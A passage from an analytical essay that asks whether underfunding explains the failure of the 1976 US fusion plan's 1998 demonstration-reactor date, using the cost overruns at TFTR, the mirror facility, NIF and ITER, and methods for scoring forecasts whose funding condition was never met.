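Najmabadi and Baker (2006), who had both led American reactor design work, gave the detailed answer in *Response to “Fusion Power”*. They traced Parkins's calculations to a study from the 1970s. They said he had assumed that far too little heat could pass through each square metre of the inner wall, which made the reactor look much larger than it had to be. He had also priced the surrounding blanket as if it were solid, although coolant made up over 80 per cent of its volume in the latest design. By their account, these errors together inflated the cost of the blanket and shield at least tenfold. Their own estimate for fusion electricity was about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to coal. Their argument about the blanket seems stronger than his. But their electricity estimate comes from a paper design by the research group that Najmabadi directed,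 and nobody had built any part of such a plant at full scale.

Robert Hirsch is the most awkward critic for the underfunding explanation, because the five funding plans were apparently his idea. Fumento quotes him saying in 2015 that tokamak power "will almost certainly be a commercial failure", which Hirsch called a tragedy given the time and money already spent. He still hoped that other designs could learn from the tokamak. If he is right, full funding would have paid for the wrong kind of DEMO, since the 1998 date was based on the tokamak. He may be wrong, and even if he is right, he could not have known it in 1976.

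The evidence probably supports nothing stronger than Merriman's verdict that technology and money were both to blame. Spending was so far below the plan that a 1998 plant was out of reach however well the physics turned out. Even with full funding, the planners would still have faced the technical problems that have occupied their successors, and some of these might have taken longer to solve than the schedule allowed.

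### Tetlock on excuses

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts on politics and economics from 284 specialists over nearly two decades. For some of the forecasts, he also asked in advance how likely each outcome would be if the expert's view of the situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was correct. He then used Bayes's rule to calculate from these answers how far each expert should change their mind. Experts whose forecasts came true became more confident by roughly the right amount, but those whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required.

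Tetlock catalogued the reasons experts gave when their forecasts failed. Some said the conditions attached to the forecast had never held. Others said an outside shock had thrown events off course, the predicted event had very nearly happened, or it was still on its way and only the timing was off. The underfunding explanation is the excuse that the conditions never held. Conn's history adds outside shocks, and "$80 billion away" adds the claim that only the timing was off.

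Tetlock did not reject all such excuses, and some must be true, since conditions do fail and shocks do happen. He was suspicious because experts turned to them mainly after being wrong. Experts who had been right seldom asked whether their conditions had held or whether they had been lucky.

The 1976 plan does better than most forecasts on this count because it stated its funding condition in writing from the start. Using underfunding to excuse fusion forecasts in general, including the breakeven dates of the early 1970s, fits Tetlock's pattern much more closely.

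His work also suggests testing the excuse by asking whether its users would accept it when it worked against them. Suppose that a DEMO had started up in 1998 on half of the Logic III budget. The condition would still have failed, so under the called-off rule the planners would have earned no credit for the date. Fusion's supporters would be unlikely to insist on applying the rule in that case.

Some defenders online do claim credit of this kind, saying both that the forecast was void because the money never came and that progress has been better than the planners expected at low funding. The comparison is legitimate in principle, since the planners did describe slower programmes. But from fiscal 1981 cumulative spending was below Logic II, so the only case left for comparison is Logic I, which had no DEMO date and, in GAO's summary, no major facilities. Almost any progress would beat that,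 the obvious example being TFTR, which the government had committed to building before the plan came out, whichever Logic it chose.

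## Evidence from the machines that were paid for

The government paid for TFTR, so anyone can compare its price, starting date and results with what the planners expected. The government also paid for a large magnetic mirror machine from the plan and for two medium-sized tokamaks. Europe and Japan built large tokamaks on steadier budgets, and ITER's cost is a rough guide to the price of the machines that were supposed to come next. If the planners misjudged the machines they got, they probably misjudged the ones Congress never funded by at least as much.

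### TFTR's price and starting date

In *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976), ERDA estimated that TFTR would cost $228 million, including future inflation, and be finished in mid-1981. Construction had already started in March 1976, according to Meade's *TFTR Anniversary Noted* (2007). The machine made its first plasma on 24 December 1982 (Machalek 1983), about a year and a half late. By then it had cost $314 million, 38 per cent more than ERDA's estimate, according to GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983). Prices probably rose faster than the planners had allowed for, so the real overrun was nearer 30 per cent.

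GAO's *Status of the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor Project* (1978) reported that the reactor's completion date had moved from June 1980 to March 1982, so the mid-1981 date in the 1976 plan was probably already a revision. In the year to December 1977, with first plasma still five years away, the project's reserve for unforeseen costs shrank from $27 million to $11 million, and its estimated cost excluding the reserve rose by 13 per cent.

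Energy Department officials blamed the government's own budgeting. The money for fiscal 1976 came late, and the project then received less than planned for three years in a row, so the work stretched out while prices rose. But the fusion budget as a whole exceeded even the Logic III figure in fiscal 1976 and 1977. The programme had the money in those years, and Congress or the department chose to spend it on other things.

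*Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor Project*, a report by the department's inspector general, found that the costs of the main building and equipment contracts had risen significantly even though the contracts were fixed-price. A major reason was that the department had awarded them without properly specifying what it wanted. More money would not have solved this problem, and a faster schedule would have left even less time to write the specifications.

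The $314 million also leaves out a lot of work. In 1978 the department expected to spend another $148.6 million from its operating budget on developing components, testing prototypes and preparing to run the machine, or 62 cents for every dollar of estimated construction cost. It did not include this in the project cost it reported, and GAO wanted Congress to see the combined 1978 estimate of $387.6 million. The planners' prices for later machines, such as $400 million for the prototype reactor, also cover only construction, although the full Logic III budget includes a large operating line for development.

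### Breakeven, expected in 1986

ERDA's written targets for TFTR did not include a value of Q. They included a temperature of 5 to 10 keV and a product of density and confinement time of at least 10 trillion seconds per cubic centimetre. In 1983 GAO gave the requirement for a working fusion reaction as about 300 trillion particles per cubic centimetre held for at least one second, thirty times the TFTR target. It was still possible for TFTR to come close to Q = 1 because fast nuclei from the heating beams would fuse with nuclei in the plasma before they slowed down.

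TFTR met its written targets. Its temperature reached 20 keV in 1986 and 45 keV in 1995, and its magnets and beams ran above their design ratings. Meade, a Princeton physicist, says it achieved "all of the original project goals". The machine also safely handled about a million curies of tritium in more than 1,000 experiments, and a power plant would also have to handle tritium safely. The programme cost $1.65 billion from design to dismantling, about five times the cost of building the machine.

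But the Energy Department had promised more than the plan did. In 1983 it hoped to demonstrate breakeven on TFTR in 1986, and Physics Today's *TFTR dedicated at Princeton* (1983) reported that the first breakeven experiments with deuterium and tritium would take place in 1986. The first high-power shot with the two fuels came on 9 December 1993, according to DOE Pulse's *Celebrating the 20th anniversary of the tritium shot heard around the world* (2014). The shot released a little over 3 MW. TFTR never reached breakeven. Its best shots in 1994 released more than 10 MW, but the beams were putting in nearly 40 MW, so Q was about 0.27.

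The seven-year delay could be partly due to the fusion budget, which fell steeply after fiscal 1984. The researchers also had a good technical reason to wait, because tritium makes the inside of a tokamak radioactive and hard to modify. They wanted to get the best results they could from deuterium first. Congress closed the machine in 1997, but by then it had run for more than fourteen years.

How well the TFTR forecasts score depends heavily on which one is scored. TFTR met the 1976 targets for the plasma, but the 1976 date was off by a year and a half, and the 1983 forecast of breakeven in 1986 was wrong. Supporters and critics can therefore each cite a forecast that supports their case.

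### Doublet III and the Poloidal Divertor Experiment

ERDA expected two tokamaks, Doublet III and Princeton's Poloidal Divertor Experiment, to start in early 1978. Doublet III started that year and the Princeton machine soon after. These dates were fairly easy to predict because construction of both machines had already begun when the planners made the forecast.

Both machines also did what the planners wanted. Later large tokamaks, including ITER, adopted Doublet III's non-circular plasma and the Princeton machine's extra magnetic fields. So the planners were good at forecasting small steps over a year or two and somewhat worse at forecasting a large step over five years. The DEMO date depended on four large steps over twenty-two years.

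### The mirror machine that never ran

The plan also included a large mirror experiment, MX, which would cost $100 million and start in 1981. It became the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, or MFTF-B, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The laboratory started building it in 1977, before a smaller machine, the Tandem Mirror Experiment, was fully running and producing data, according to LastTechAge's *The MFTF-B story* (2013). The smaller machine tested a new design, in which a long straight section holds most of the plasma and a mirror at each end reduces leakage from it. Livermore liked the early results and redesigned the big machine to match, so the original mirror became one end of it.

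Construction ended in February 1986. On 21 February, 300 people attended the machine's dedication, and the government shut it down the same day without running an experiment. Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* reports that the energy secretary, John Herrington, wrote to the laboratory that it was frustrating "but we must bring the deficit under control". Congressman Pete Stark told the House that the country had spent eight years and $350 million on it.

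Other sources give different costs. *Fusion's $372-million mothball* (Science, 1987) gives the largest figure, while *National Lab Briefs* (The Scientist) gives $246 million, which may cover only construction. In FY1978 dollars, $372 million is about $250 million, or 2.5 times the $100 million in the plan. Much of the increase paid for a larger and more ambitious machine than MX, so this ratio exaggerates the overrun on any one design. A sponsor who had budgeted $100 million would still have a budget problem.

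Energy Department officials told GAO in 1983 that funding had kept mirrors from developing as fast as tokamaks, and some scientists put mirrors at least three years behind. The budget request for that year was $96 million for mirrors and over $170 million for tokamaks. The closure was also officially a budget decision. A defender of the underfunding explanation could fairly say that the government wasted most of $372 million by refusing to pay for the experiments.

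Yet the decision to build had never rested on strong evidence. Mirror reactor designs in 1976 had a Q of barely more than 1. Edwin Kintner, the head of the fusion division, later said he had wanted "these tokamak guys to have to look over their shoulders". T. Kenneth Fowler, who ran the mirror programme, defended the choice in the same 1987 article: "Building big machines is a mixture of lead times, resources, prudence and gambling." By the early 1980s the smaller machine had serious problems, which suggested that the larger one would not work as its designers had predicted.

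The plan, too, committed to a machine before the results came in. It scheduled the formal review of mirrors for 1982 but put the first $15 million for MX in the fiscal 1978 budget. Under Logic III, MX would have been finished sooner and the laboratory could have run it, which would have shown whether tandem mirrors worked at that size. Running it would not have turned a poor concept into a good one, and Logic III then set aside another $400 million for a mirror prototype.

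### Europe and Japan

The other two large tokamaks of the period were the Joint European Torus (JET) in England and JT-60 in Japan. The programmes that built them had purchasing power that grew or roughly held steady in the early 1980s, while the American programme's purchasing power fell.

JET took about five years to build, from 1978 to June 1983, compared with nearly seven for TFTR. JT-60 followed in April 1985. Steady funding may well have helped with construction, though TFTR was the first of the three and its builders had the least to copy.

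It helped much less with the results. JET did not use tritium until 1991 and had its best results with it in 1997, fourteen years after its first plasma. TFTR had taken eleven years to reach its first high-power shot. JET's best shot released about 16 MW from roughly 24 MW of heating, a Q of about 0.67. JT-60 never used tritium, but its researchers calculated from deuterium experiments in the 1990s that an equivalent plasma with tritium would have had a Q slightly above 1. Dean writes that all three machines achieved conditions "approximating" breakeven, which is generous given that Q was 0.27 in TFTR and 0.67 in JET.

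*Comparative Assessment of World Research Efforts on Magnetic Confinement Fusion* predicted that JET and the upgraded JT-60 would go well beyond TFTR before the mid-1990s. It also predicted that Europe and Japan would overtake the United States in fusion technology by a substantial margin if current trends continued. JET did go beyond TFTR, but a few years later than predicted. Europe and Japan did not then build a prototype power reactor or a DEMO of their own. Like the United States, they planned ITER as their next big machine.

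Neither programme had anything like a Logic III budget, so comparing them tests only the weaker claim that the American results were late because the American budget was erratic, not what full funding would have achieved. JET was a well-supported machine of this size, and it also needed more than a decade to get from first plasma to its best results and fell short of breakeven.

### A laser with enough money

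Livermore's next big project, the National Ignition Facility, lies outside the 1976 plan because it uses lasers instead of magnetic fields. It is relevant here because the government was willing to pay for it in full, since the nuclear weapons programme wanted it.

GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) gives the original estimate as $2.1 billion, with completion in 2002. The Energy Department added $100 million and two years in 1997, then announced up to $350 million more and another two years in 1999. The next estimate was $3.3 billion, with completion in 2008. GAO thought the true cost was closer to $4 billion because the department had left out research that the project needed, as GAO had also found with TFTR twenty-two years earlier.

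Lack of money doesn't explain the delay or the cost overrun at the National Ignition Facility. Livermore finished the laser in 2009, seven years late, and the revised cost was $3.45 billion, 60 per cent above the original estimate. GAO blamed failures of management and oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Ignition Facility*, which gives the cost figures, identifies the root cause as a project team without enough experience of large, complex projects.

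The performance target slipped as well. Dean wrote in 2004 that the laser was meant to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. The first shot to release more fusion energy than the laser light delivered to the target came in December 2022, about twelve years later. This partly supports the underfunding explanation, because with steady funding researchers kept working through a decade of disappointing results and eventually succeeded. But anyone who had used the 2010 date to justify the project could not have blamed the budget for the delay.

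### What ITER costs

Nobody built the machines that the planners wanted after TFTR, so the plan's claims about them are harder to check. The closest equivalent is ITER, which is designed to release ten times as much fusion power as the heating power supplied to it, for minutes at a time. That covers most of what the planners wanted from their prototype. ITER will also test components for power plants, as their engineering test reactor was meant to. Their experimental power reactor was supposed to generate electricity, which ITER will not do.

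In 1997 the latest estimate of ITER's total cost was $11.4 billion (about $4.6 billion in FY1978 dollars), according to a presidential panel that Dean quotes. The panel suggested that a smaller, cheaper machine might make it easier for the partners to agree, and they later shrank the design to cut its cost by about half. That saving has since disappeared. The ITER Organization's own figure was about $22 billion by 2018, and in 2024 it announced another €5 billion in costs. Together these sums are very roughly $7 billion in FY1978 dollars. There is no exact official total, because the members build most of the parts themselves and each counts the cost in its own way.

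| Machines in the plan | Planners' price, billions of FY1978 dollars | ITER's 1997 estimate as a multiple | ITER's recent cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype or ignition test reactor | 0.4 | 12 | 17 |
| Experimental power reactor | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Both, plus the engineering test reactor | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4 |

The first row is unfair to the planners because ITER is far bigger than anything they had in mind as the next step, and its superconducting magnets let it run for much longer. Scientists could study ignition for much less money with a small machine that has copper magnets and runs in short pulses. In 1990, American scientists wanted $800 million for such a machine, the Compact Ignition Tokamak. That is almost exactly the planners' $400 million after inflation, though nobody knows whether the final cost would have stayed at $800 million.

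The last row is the fairest comparison, and even there ITER costs several times as much as the machines whose work it would partly do. International politics explains some of the difference. The seven members divide the manufacturing to give each one's industry some work, so several countries make parts for the same component. An American machine under one manager would probably have cost less, though experience with the National Ignition Facility suggests that having one manager doesn't guarantee lower costs.

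ITER's schedule has slipped even more than its cost has grown. The early delays were mostly due to money and politics. Dean attributes the partners' failure to start construction in the 1990s to "a variety of reasons, mostly financial", and the partners then argued over whether to build the machine in France or Japan. They signed the construction agreement in 2006, about eighteen years after design work started. If they had found the money sooner, they might have saved ten years or more.

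From 2006 onwards, money was a smaller part of ITER's problem. The original schedule had first plasma in 2016, but the one ITER proposed in 2024 has research operations starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039. Congress withheld nearly all of the American contribution for fiscal 2008, but one year's shortfall from a member with a small share doesn't explain an eighteen-year delay. Outside reviewers criticised the management in 2013. Manufacturers delivered vacuum vessel sections that did not fit together properly, and corrosion cracked cooling pipes in the thermal shield. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator halted welding of the vessel until its safety concerns were resolved. The pandemic also slowed factories in several countries.

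Logic III made no allowance for most of these problems. The planners gave their prototype six years from first funding to operation, and their DEMO seven. Neither schedule leaves much time for a regulator to halt the work or for a supplier to remake a part as tall as a four-storey building.

### The overruns applied to Logic III

The four overrun factors are rough. TFTR's was 1.3 after adjusting for inflation. The National Ignition Facility's was about 1.7, between the department's figure and GAO's. The mirror machine's was 2.5, and ITER's was about 4 compared with the three machines whose work it overlaps.

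Logic III set aside $5.5 billion for construction. Suppose that every machine overran by the same factor, and that Congress provided exactly the Logic III budget until 1998 and then held it at its peak of $1,041 million a year in FY1978 dollars. Running and equipping the laboratories at the 1998 level would take $594 million a year, leaving $447 million a year to finish the machines. The DEMO's delay in years would be the extra construction cost divided by $447 million.

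About $2 billion of the construction budget was for alternatives to the tokamak. Dean describes how fusion managers cut these in the 1980s to protect the tokamak. For the last column, I assume that they cut all of them and spent the whole $5.5 billion on tokamaks and engineering facilities.

| Overrun factor | Like | Construction bill for all machines, $ billion | DEMO, with all approaches | DEMO, tokamak only |
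|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The plan | 5.5 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 1.3 | TFTR | 7.2 | 2002 | 1998 |
| 1.7 | National Ignition Facility | 9.4 | 2007 | 1999 |
| 2.5 | Mirror Fusion Test Facility | 13.8 | 2016 | 2005 |
| 4.0 | ITER | 22.0 | 2035 | 2017 |

The planners' budget could have absorbed overruns of up to about 57 per cent, without more money from Congress, if the managers had dropped every backup to the tokamak. On paper, an overrun like TFTR's would then not have delayed the DEMO. But with no backup, a disappointing tokamak would have ended the programme.

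Larger overruns would still have made the program miss its schedule. If all the approaches had been kept going and overruns had reached a factor of 2.5, the total cost by the time the DEMO ran would have been about $35 billion instead of $15.5 billion, because the laboratories would have had to stay open for another eighteen years.

Projects can run late without any shortage of money, so the dates are worth examining separately. TFTR produced its first plasma 77 months after the plan was published instead of the planned 60, or 1.3 times as long. If the whole 22-year schedule had stretched in the same proportion, the DEMO would have started up in about 2005, which is also the date on the planners' pessimistic path. The mirror machine took about 1.9 times as long as planned, and stretching the schedule by that factor would put the DEMO's startup in about 2018.

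These sums also assume that each machine works as its designers hoped, and results from the early 1980s suggest that one would not have. In the 1970s many researchers expected a tokamak to hold its heat about as well under strong heating as under weak heating. Around 1980, experiments with more powerful beams showed that confinement got worse as heating increased. The 1982 discovery in West Germany recovered about a factor of two in confinement. But under Logic III, the US would have chosen a prototype after the 1979 review and started paying for it before the review, so the designers would have relied on the older, more favorable measurements. They would probably have made the machine too small to reach its goals.

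The pessimistic path allowed for trouble of about this kind, but it assumed that money and construction would go to plan. A further delay as long as TFTR's would move its date from 2005 to about 2014. To meet the 1998 date, the planners would have needed their reference results in physics, overruns no larger than TFTR's and almost no delays. No large fusion machine since then has met all three conditions.

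### How far to trust the factors

Four overruns are too few to give a reliable average, and they measure different things. TFTR is the only case where the planners priced a particular machine that the government then built. The mirror facility changed design halfway through, the National Ignition Facility does not confine plasma with a magnetic field, and the ITER figure compares one machine with three that were never built. The DEMO date could fall almost anywhere between 1998 and 2035, depending on which row is used.

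A supporter of the 1976 plan can also object that the calculation is circular, because late or insufficient funding caused some of the overruns. A project that takes longer pays its staff for longer and buys its materials at higher prices. If Energy Department officials were right, TFTR's early cost growth happened this way, and a properly funded programme would have avoided it. If stretched budgets caused half of TFTR's overrun, the calculation should use a factor of 1.15, and the DEMO is only two years late even with every approach kept alive. ITER's costs have grown for the same reason, since the organisation has had to support a large staff through each delay.

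The objection is strong for TFTR but hardly applies to the National Ignition Facility, which had the money and still cost at least 60 per cent more than planned. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the planners had a design, contractors and a building site when they priced TFTR but only placeholder prices for the next three machines. By 1990 the estimate for a DEMO had already risen by about two thirds after inflation. TFTR's 1.3 is therefore more likely to be the low end for the later machines than the middle.

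Each of these machines was also the first of its kind, and such machines usually cost more than their successors. A second ITER would probably cost less than the first. Lower costs for later machines would help a commercial fusion industry but not Logic III, because each machine in that plan would also have been the first of its kind.

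## Ways to test a forecast whose condition was not met

The overruns on TFTR and the later machines suggest that the planners' cost estimates were too low, but they do not show whether the 1998 date was wrong. Under the called-off rule, that date has no score because Congress never funded Logic III. Other forecasters also rely on assumptions that may fail. Climate scientists assume a level of greenhouse gas emissions, central banks assume an interest rate, and energy analysts assume research budgets and sales. They have found ways to judge a forecast after its assumption fails, and a reader can try most of them on the 1976 plan.

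### Old climate models and real emissions

One test is to run the forecaster's own model with the inputs that actually occurred and compare its output with what happened. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, did something close to this for 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each projection with observed warming from its year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first.

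They made the comparison twice. The first time, they simply checked the projected warming per decade against the thermometers. The second time, they divided the warming by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other pollutants trap at the Earth's surface and in the air. For both the model and the real world they calculated

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature) ÷ (change in forcing)

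where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A model that gets this ratio right has the climate right, even if its authors guessed the emissions wrong.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on the plain comparison, and 14 were on the ratio of warming to forcing. The best-known case is the 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which featured in testimony to Congress that year. Hansen called the middle of his three scenarios, Scenario B, "perhaps the most plausible". It overestimated the warming by about 54 per cent, but its forcing also grew 27 per cent faster than the real forcing, mainly because people released less methane and fewer halocarbons (gases used in refrigerators and sprays) than he had assumed. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21 per cent per unit of forcing, which is within the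 uncertainty of the measurements.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave every projection a skill score, which is roughly 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one worse than the no-warming forecast scores below 0. Scenario B's 54 per cent error gives a score of about 0.46, close to the published 0.48.

| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
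|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C (drastic cuts) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average score did not change, as eight projections scored better on the ratio, eight scored worse and one stayed the same. Some of the 1970s models had predicted the temperature well because two of their errors cancelled out. They left out the oceans' slow uptake of heat, which made them too sensitive, and every gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low.

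The best feature of the method is that it corrects successes as well as failures. When Hausfather and colleagues applied it, some forecasts that had looked accurate looked less so. Tetlock's experts, by contrast, looked for failed conditions mainly when they had been wrong. Anyone can repeat the work because RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, links to all the data and code. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, later printed both comparisons side by side in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

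The shortcut of dividing output by input works only if the two are roughly proportional. Hansen's three scenarios came from the same model, so they should all pass or all fail, yet A and B pass and C fails. In Scenario C, forcing is nearly flat after 2000 while the oceans are still warming in response to earlier emissions, so warming is no longer proportional to forcing. Some old models also have wide margins of error. Manabe's score of 0.51 could be anything from −0.11 to 0.94, so "consistent with observations" can be an easy test to pass.

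### Inflation forecasts on an assumed interest rate

Central banks have a similar problem because they set the interest rate that their forecasts assume. The Bank of England, for example, has published inflation forecasts both for an unchanged rate and for the path that financial markets expect. Suppose a bank forecasts inflation of 2 per cent in two years if its rate stays at 4 per cent. It then raises the rate to 5 per cent, and inflation comes out at 2 per cent. If the bank's model implies that a one-point rise lowers inflation by 0.3 points over two years, the bank should have expected 1.7 per cent at the higher rate. Its adjusted forecast was therefore 0.3 points too low, even though the original forecast matched the outcome.

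Economists can make this correction, or score only the first few quarters of the forecast, before a change in interest rates has had time to affect prices much. The correction relies on the model's own figure of 0.3, which is itself being tested. If the true effect is 0.6, the correction removes only half of the error caused by the change in rates. A bank usually departs from the assumed rate because inflation has surprised it, so the correction matters most in years when the forecast was already going wrong.

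### Re-running the 1976 plan

The Energy Research and Development Administration's summary volume gives costs for four programmes but no formula for turning a yearly budget into a DEMO date. A reader who wants a date for any other budget has to draw a line through those four points.

The simplest line treats the total cost as a fixed sum for machines and development plus a yearly charge for keeping the programme open. Logic II costs $724 million more than Logic III and takes seven years longer, which implies a charge of about $103 million a year in FY1978 dollars. Logic III costs $748 million more than Logic IV and takes five years longer, which implies about $150 million a year. Both lines fit the planners' figures reasonably well, and they give these dates for a flat budget from fiscal 1978:

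| Flat yearly budget, FY1978 dollars | DEMO date, line through Logics II and III | DEMO date, line through Logics III and IV |
|---|---|---|
| $580 million (Logic II's average) | 2005 | 2006 |
| $255 million (average provided, fiscal 1978 to 1988) | 2065 | 2094 |
| $149 million (fiscal 1988 request) | about 2270 | Never |

The two lines agree within a year at Logic II's budget, but they are three decades apart at the average budget Congress provided and do not agree at all at the 1988 level. Real spending fell below every programme the planners had costed, so an estimate for actual spending has to be extrapolated. A reader could instead work through the detailed costs of each machine in the plan's second volume, but the planners' figures stop at the same point.

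The gap between assumed and actual inputs is also larger for fusion than in the climate cases where the comparison worked well. The forcing in Hansen's Scenario A grew about twice as fast as the real forcing. Logic III's budget for fiscal 1978 to 1988 was 2.6 times what Congress provided, and the ratio grew after that.

A re-run is a useful test only if the forecaster and the sceptics expected different results. Every date in the last two rows of the table is in the future, so the planners' own figures, re-run with the real budgets, imply that there should be no DEMO today. There isn't one, but the sceptics expected that too, so the result is not evidence for the planners over the sceptics. The climate models did better because a forecast of no warming would have been clearly wrong by 2017.

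### "About $80-billion away"

Another approach is to forecast how much money is needed instead of a date. The MIT group did this on Slashdot in 2012 when it said fusion was "about $80-billion away" rather than a number of years away. The 1976 plan came close to this approach. Its abstract estimated that reaching a DEMO would cost "roughly $15 billion", with the date ranging from 1993 to 2005 depending on near-term funding and progress.

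A forecast indexed to total spending seldom has to be called off. If the money comes slowly, the forecaster and the critics wait until the total reaches the stated sum and then check whether a plant has been built. This is fair only if a given sum buys the same progress however fast it arrives. The plan's yearly budgets can be used to test this assumption, because they show how much would have been spent under each Logic by the time the experimental power reactor, the machine before the DEMO, was paid for.

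| | Logic II | Logic III | Logic IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of construction money for the experimental power reactor | 1997 | 1991 | 1988 |
| Total spent since fiscal 1978, billions of FY1978 dollars | 10.3 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Total spent when the DEMO runs | 16.2 | 15.5 | 14.8 |

In these three cases, money is a much better measure of progress than time. The dates for the experimental power reactor are nine years apart, but the sums differ by only 7 per cent. Some of that agreement comes from the planners' use of round prices.

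Cumulative spending is an unreliable measure of progress towards fusion when the pace is very fast or very slow, because the total needed depends on the pace. Among the planners' cases, the total is lowest for Logic IV, which spends about $920 million a year, and it rises if the government goes much faster or much slower. Logic V, the crash programme, needs $20.1 billion, and the lines drawn above imply that a programme spending $255 million a year would need between $22 billion and $30 billion. In 1978 the remaining cost of fusion was therefore $15 billion, $20 billion or $30 billion, depending on how quickly Congress meant to spend.

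The problem is worse when the budget is very small. If keeping the programme open costs between $103 million and $150 million a year, a government that spends $149 million puts at most $46 million toward the plant, and perhaps nothing. Adding up the yearly budgets would still count the full $149 million as progress.

A test based on total spending should also account for how the money was spent. Between fiscal 1978 and 1988 the programme received $2.8 billion, the same amount as planned spending under Logic III through fiscal 1982. Measuring progress by total spending would therefore put the real programme of 1988 level with the planned programme of 1982. But the planned programme would have spent $961 million of that on construction, including much of a prototype reactor, whereas the real one had spent $525 million on construction.

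The MIT group did not say how much of its $80 billion would be spent each year. In the same answer, it gave 2040 as the official date for a DEMO and thought a crash programme could probably build one in about twenty years. The $80 billion works out to about $2.9 billion a year on the official schedule or $4 billion a year on the crash schedule. If fusion laboratories cost money to keep open, the two programmes would not have the same total cost.

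The group counted "worldwide funding", which raises the question of whose spending speeds progress. *The structure of technological learning* examines the same question for the cost of electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Analysts usually assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total produced worldwide doubles. They could instead assume that each region, or each type of electrolyser, learns mostly from its own production. The paper's calculations show that this choice can change the forecast materially even when the percentage is the same.

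Suppose cost falls 20 per cent each time production doubles. If world production grows from 1 unit to 8, it doubles three times and the cost falls to 51 per cent of its starting level. If a country's own production grows only from 1 unit to 2 in those years and the country learns nothing from abroad, its cost falls to 80 per cent. Either measure of production is defensible, so a forecaster who had not chosen between them could claim to be right over a wide range of outcomes.

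The MIT group's $80 billion condition would be testable if the group had specified which countries' and private investors' spending counts, which year's dollars to use, and how to value the parts that ITER's members build themselves. Without those rules, a supporter can always claim that spending has not yet reached $80 billion.

### Scoring only the machines that Congress paid for

A forecaster's plan usually contains early steps whose condition was met, and critics can score the forecast on those alone. Of four machines in the 1976 plan that the government built, two (Doublet III and the Poloidal Divertor Experiment) started about when the planners expected, TFTR was a year and a half late, and the mirror machine never ran.

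This can't be read as the planners' general success rate, because the government did not pick the four at random. Suppose a plan has five easy machines, each with an 80 per cent chance of starting on time, and five hard ones, each with a 30 per cent chance. If a sponsor pays for all ten, 5.5 will start on time on average. If it pays for four easy machines and one hard one, an average of 3.5 of the five will, so the planners' expected success rate rises from 55 to 70 per cent even though their ability has not changed.

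The standard statistical correction is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of being included. An easy machine had a four in five chance of being funded, so it counts as 1.25 machines, and a hard one had a one in five chance, so it counts as five. On average, this restores the record to 55 per cent, but the one hard machine now makes up half the total. The planners score about 40 per cent if that machine is late and about 90 per cent if it is on time.

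The repair does not work for fusion because there is nothing to weight. The machines planned after TFTR on the path to the DEMO were the hard ones, and Congress paid for none of them.

Full funding would not have removed the bias either. Each large machine depended on good results from earlier ones, so only designs that had already done well would have reached construction. A critic who scored those machines in 1998 would have learned more about how well the planners followed up a success than about how well they judged tokamaks, mirrors and theta pinches in 1976.

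### Separate marks for the budget and for the plant

A predicted date that depends on funding combines two forecasts, one of how much funding will come and one of what it will achieve. Either can be wrong without the other, so it makes sense to score them separately.

The old climate projections can be scored separately on the forcing they assumed and on the warming they predicted for a given forcing. Most overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million, and in eight of the 17 the forcing was significantly stronger or weaker than the real one. They were much more accurate about how much a given forcing warms the planet. Hausfather and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect climate modellers to predict emissions, which depend on politics, technology and economic growth. That is fair, but Hansen made a mild forecast of emissions when he called one scenario the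 most plausible, and it was 27 per cent too high.

The logarithmic score makes the separation exact. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and because probabilities multiply, the penalties add:

penalty for the whole forecast = penalty for the money forecast + penalty for the plant forecast

Suppose two forecasters in 1976 both give a 60 per cent chance of a plant by 1998 if Congress funds Logic III. The cautious forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that Congress will fund it, and the booster gives 90 per cent. Congress does not fund it. Neither plant forecast is scored, but the cautious forecaster gets a penalty of −ln 0.8, or 0.22, for the funding forecast, and the booster gets −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Under the called-off rule alone, neither would have been penalized.

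The planners would have received no score on funding, because they left that decision to others and declined to predict it. But they planned Logic III in detail as their reference case, and a reader could easily have concluded that they expected its level of funding. If they did, they were wrong from the first year.

Scoring the physics and budget forecasts separately is less useful when the sponsor adjusts funding in response to results, as the planners expected theirs to do. A physicist who correctly predicted trouble with the plasma would also have predicted the funding shortfall, so treating the budget forecast as purely political would deny the physicist credit for getting the physics right.

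### Experts on the future cost of energy

Energy researchers often ask panels of experts what a technology will cost in some future year if governments spend a stated amount on research. The 1976 planners answered nearly the same question. For several technologies, the year the experts were asked about has now arrived.

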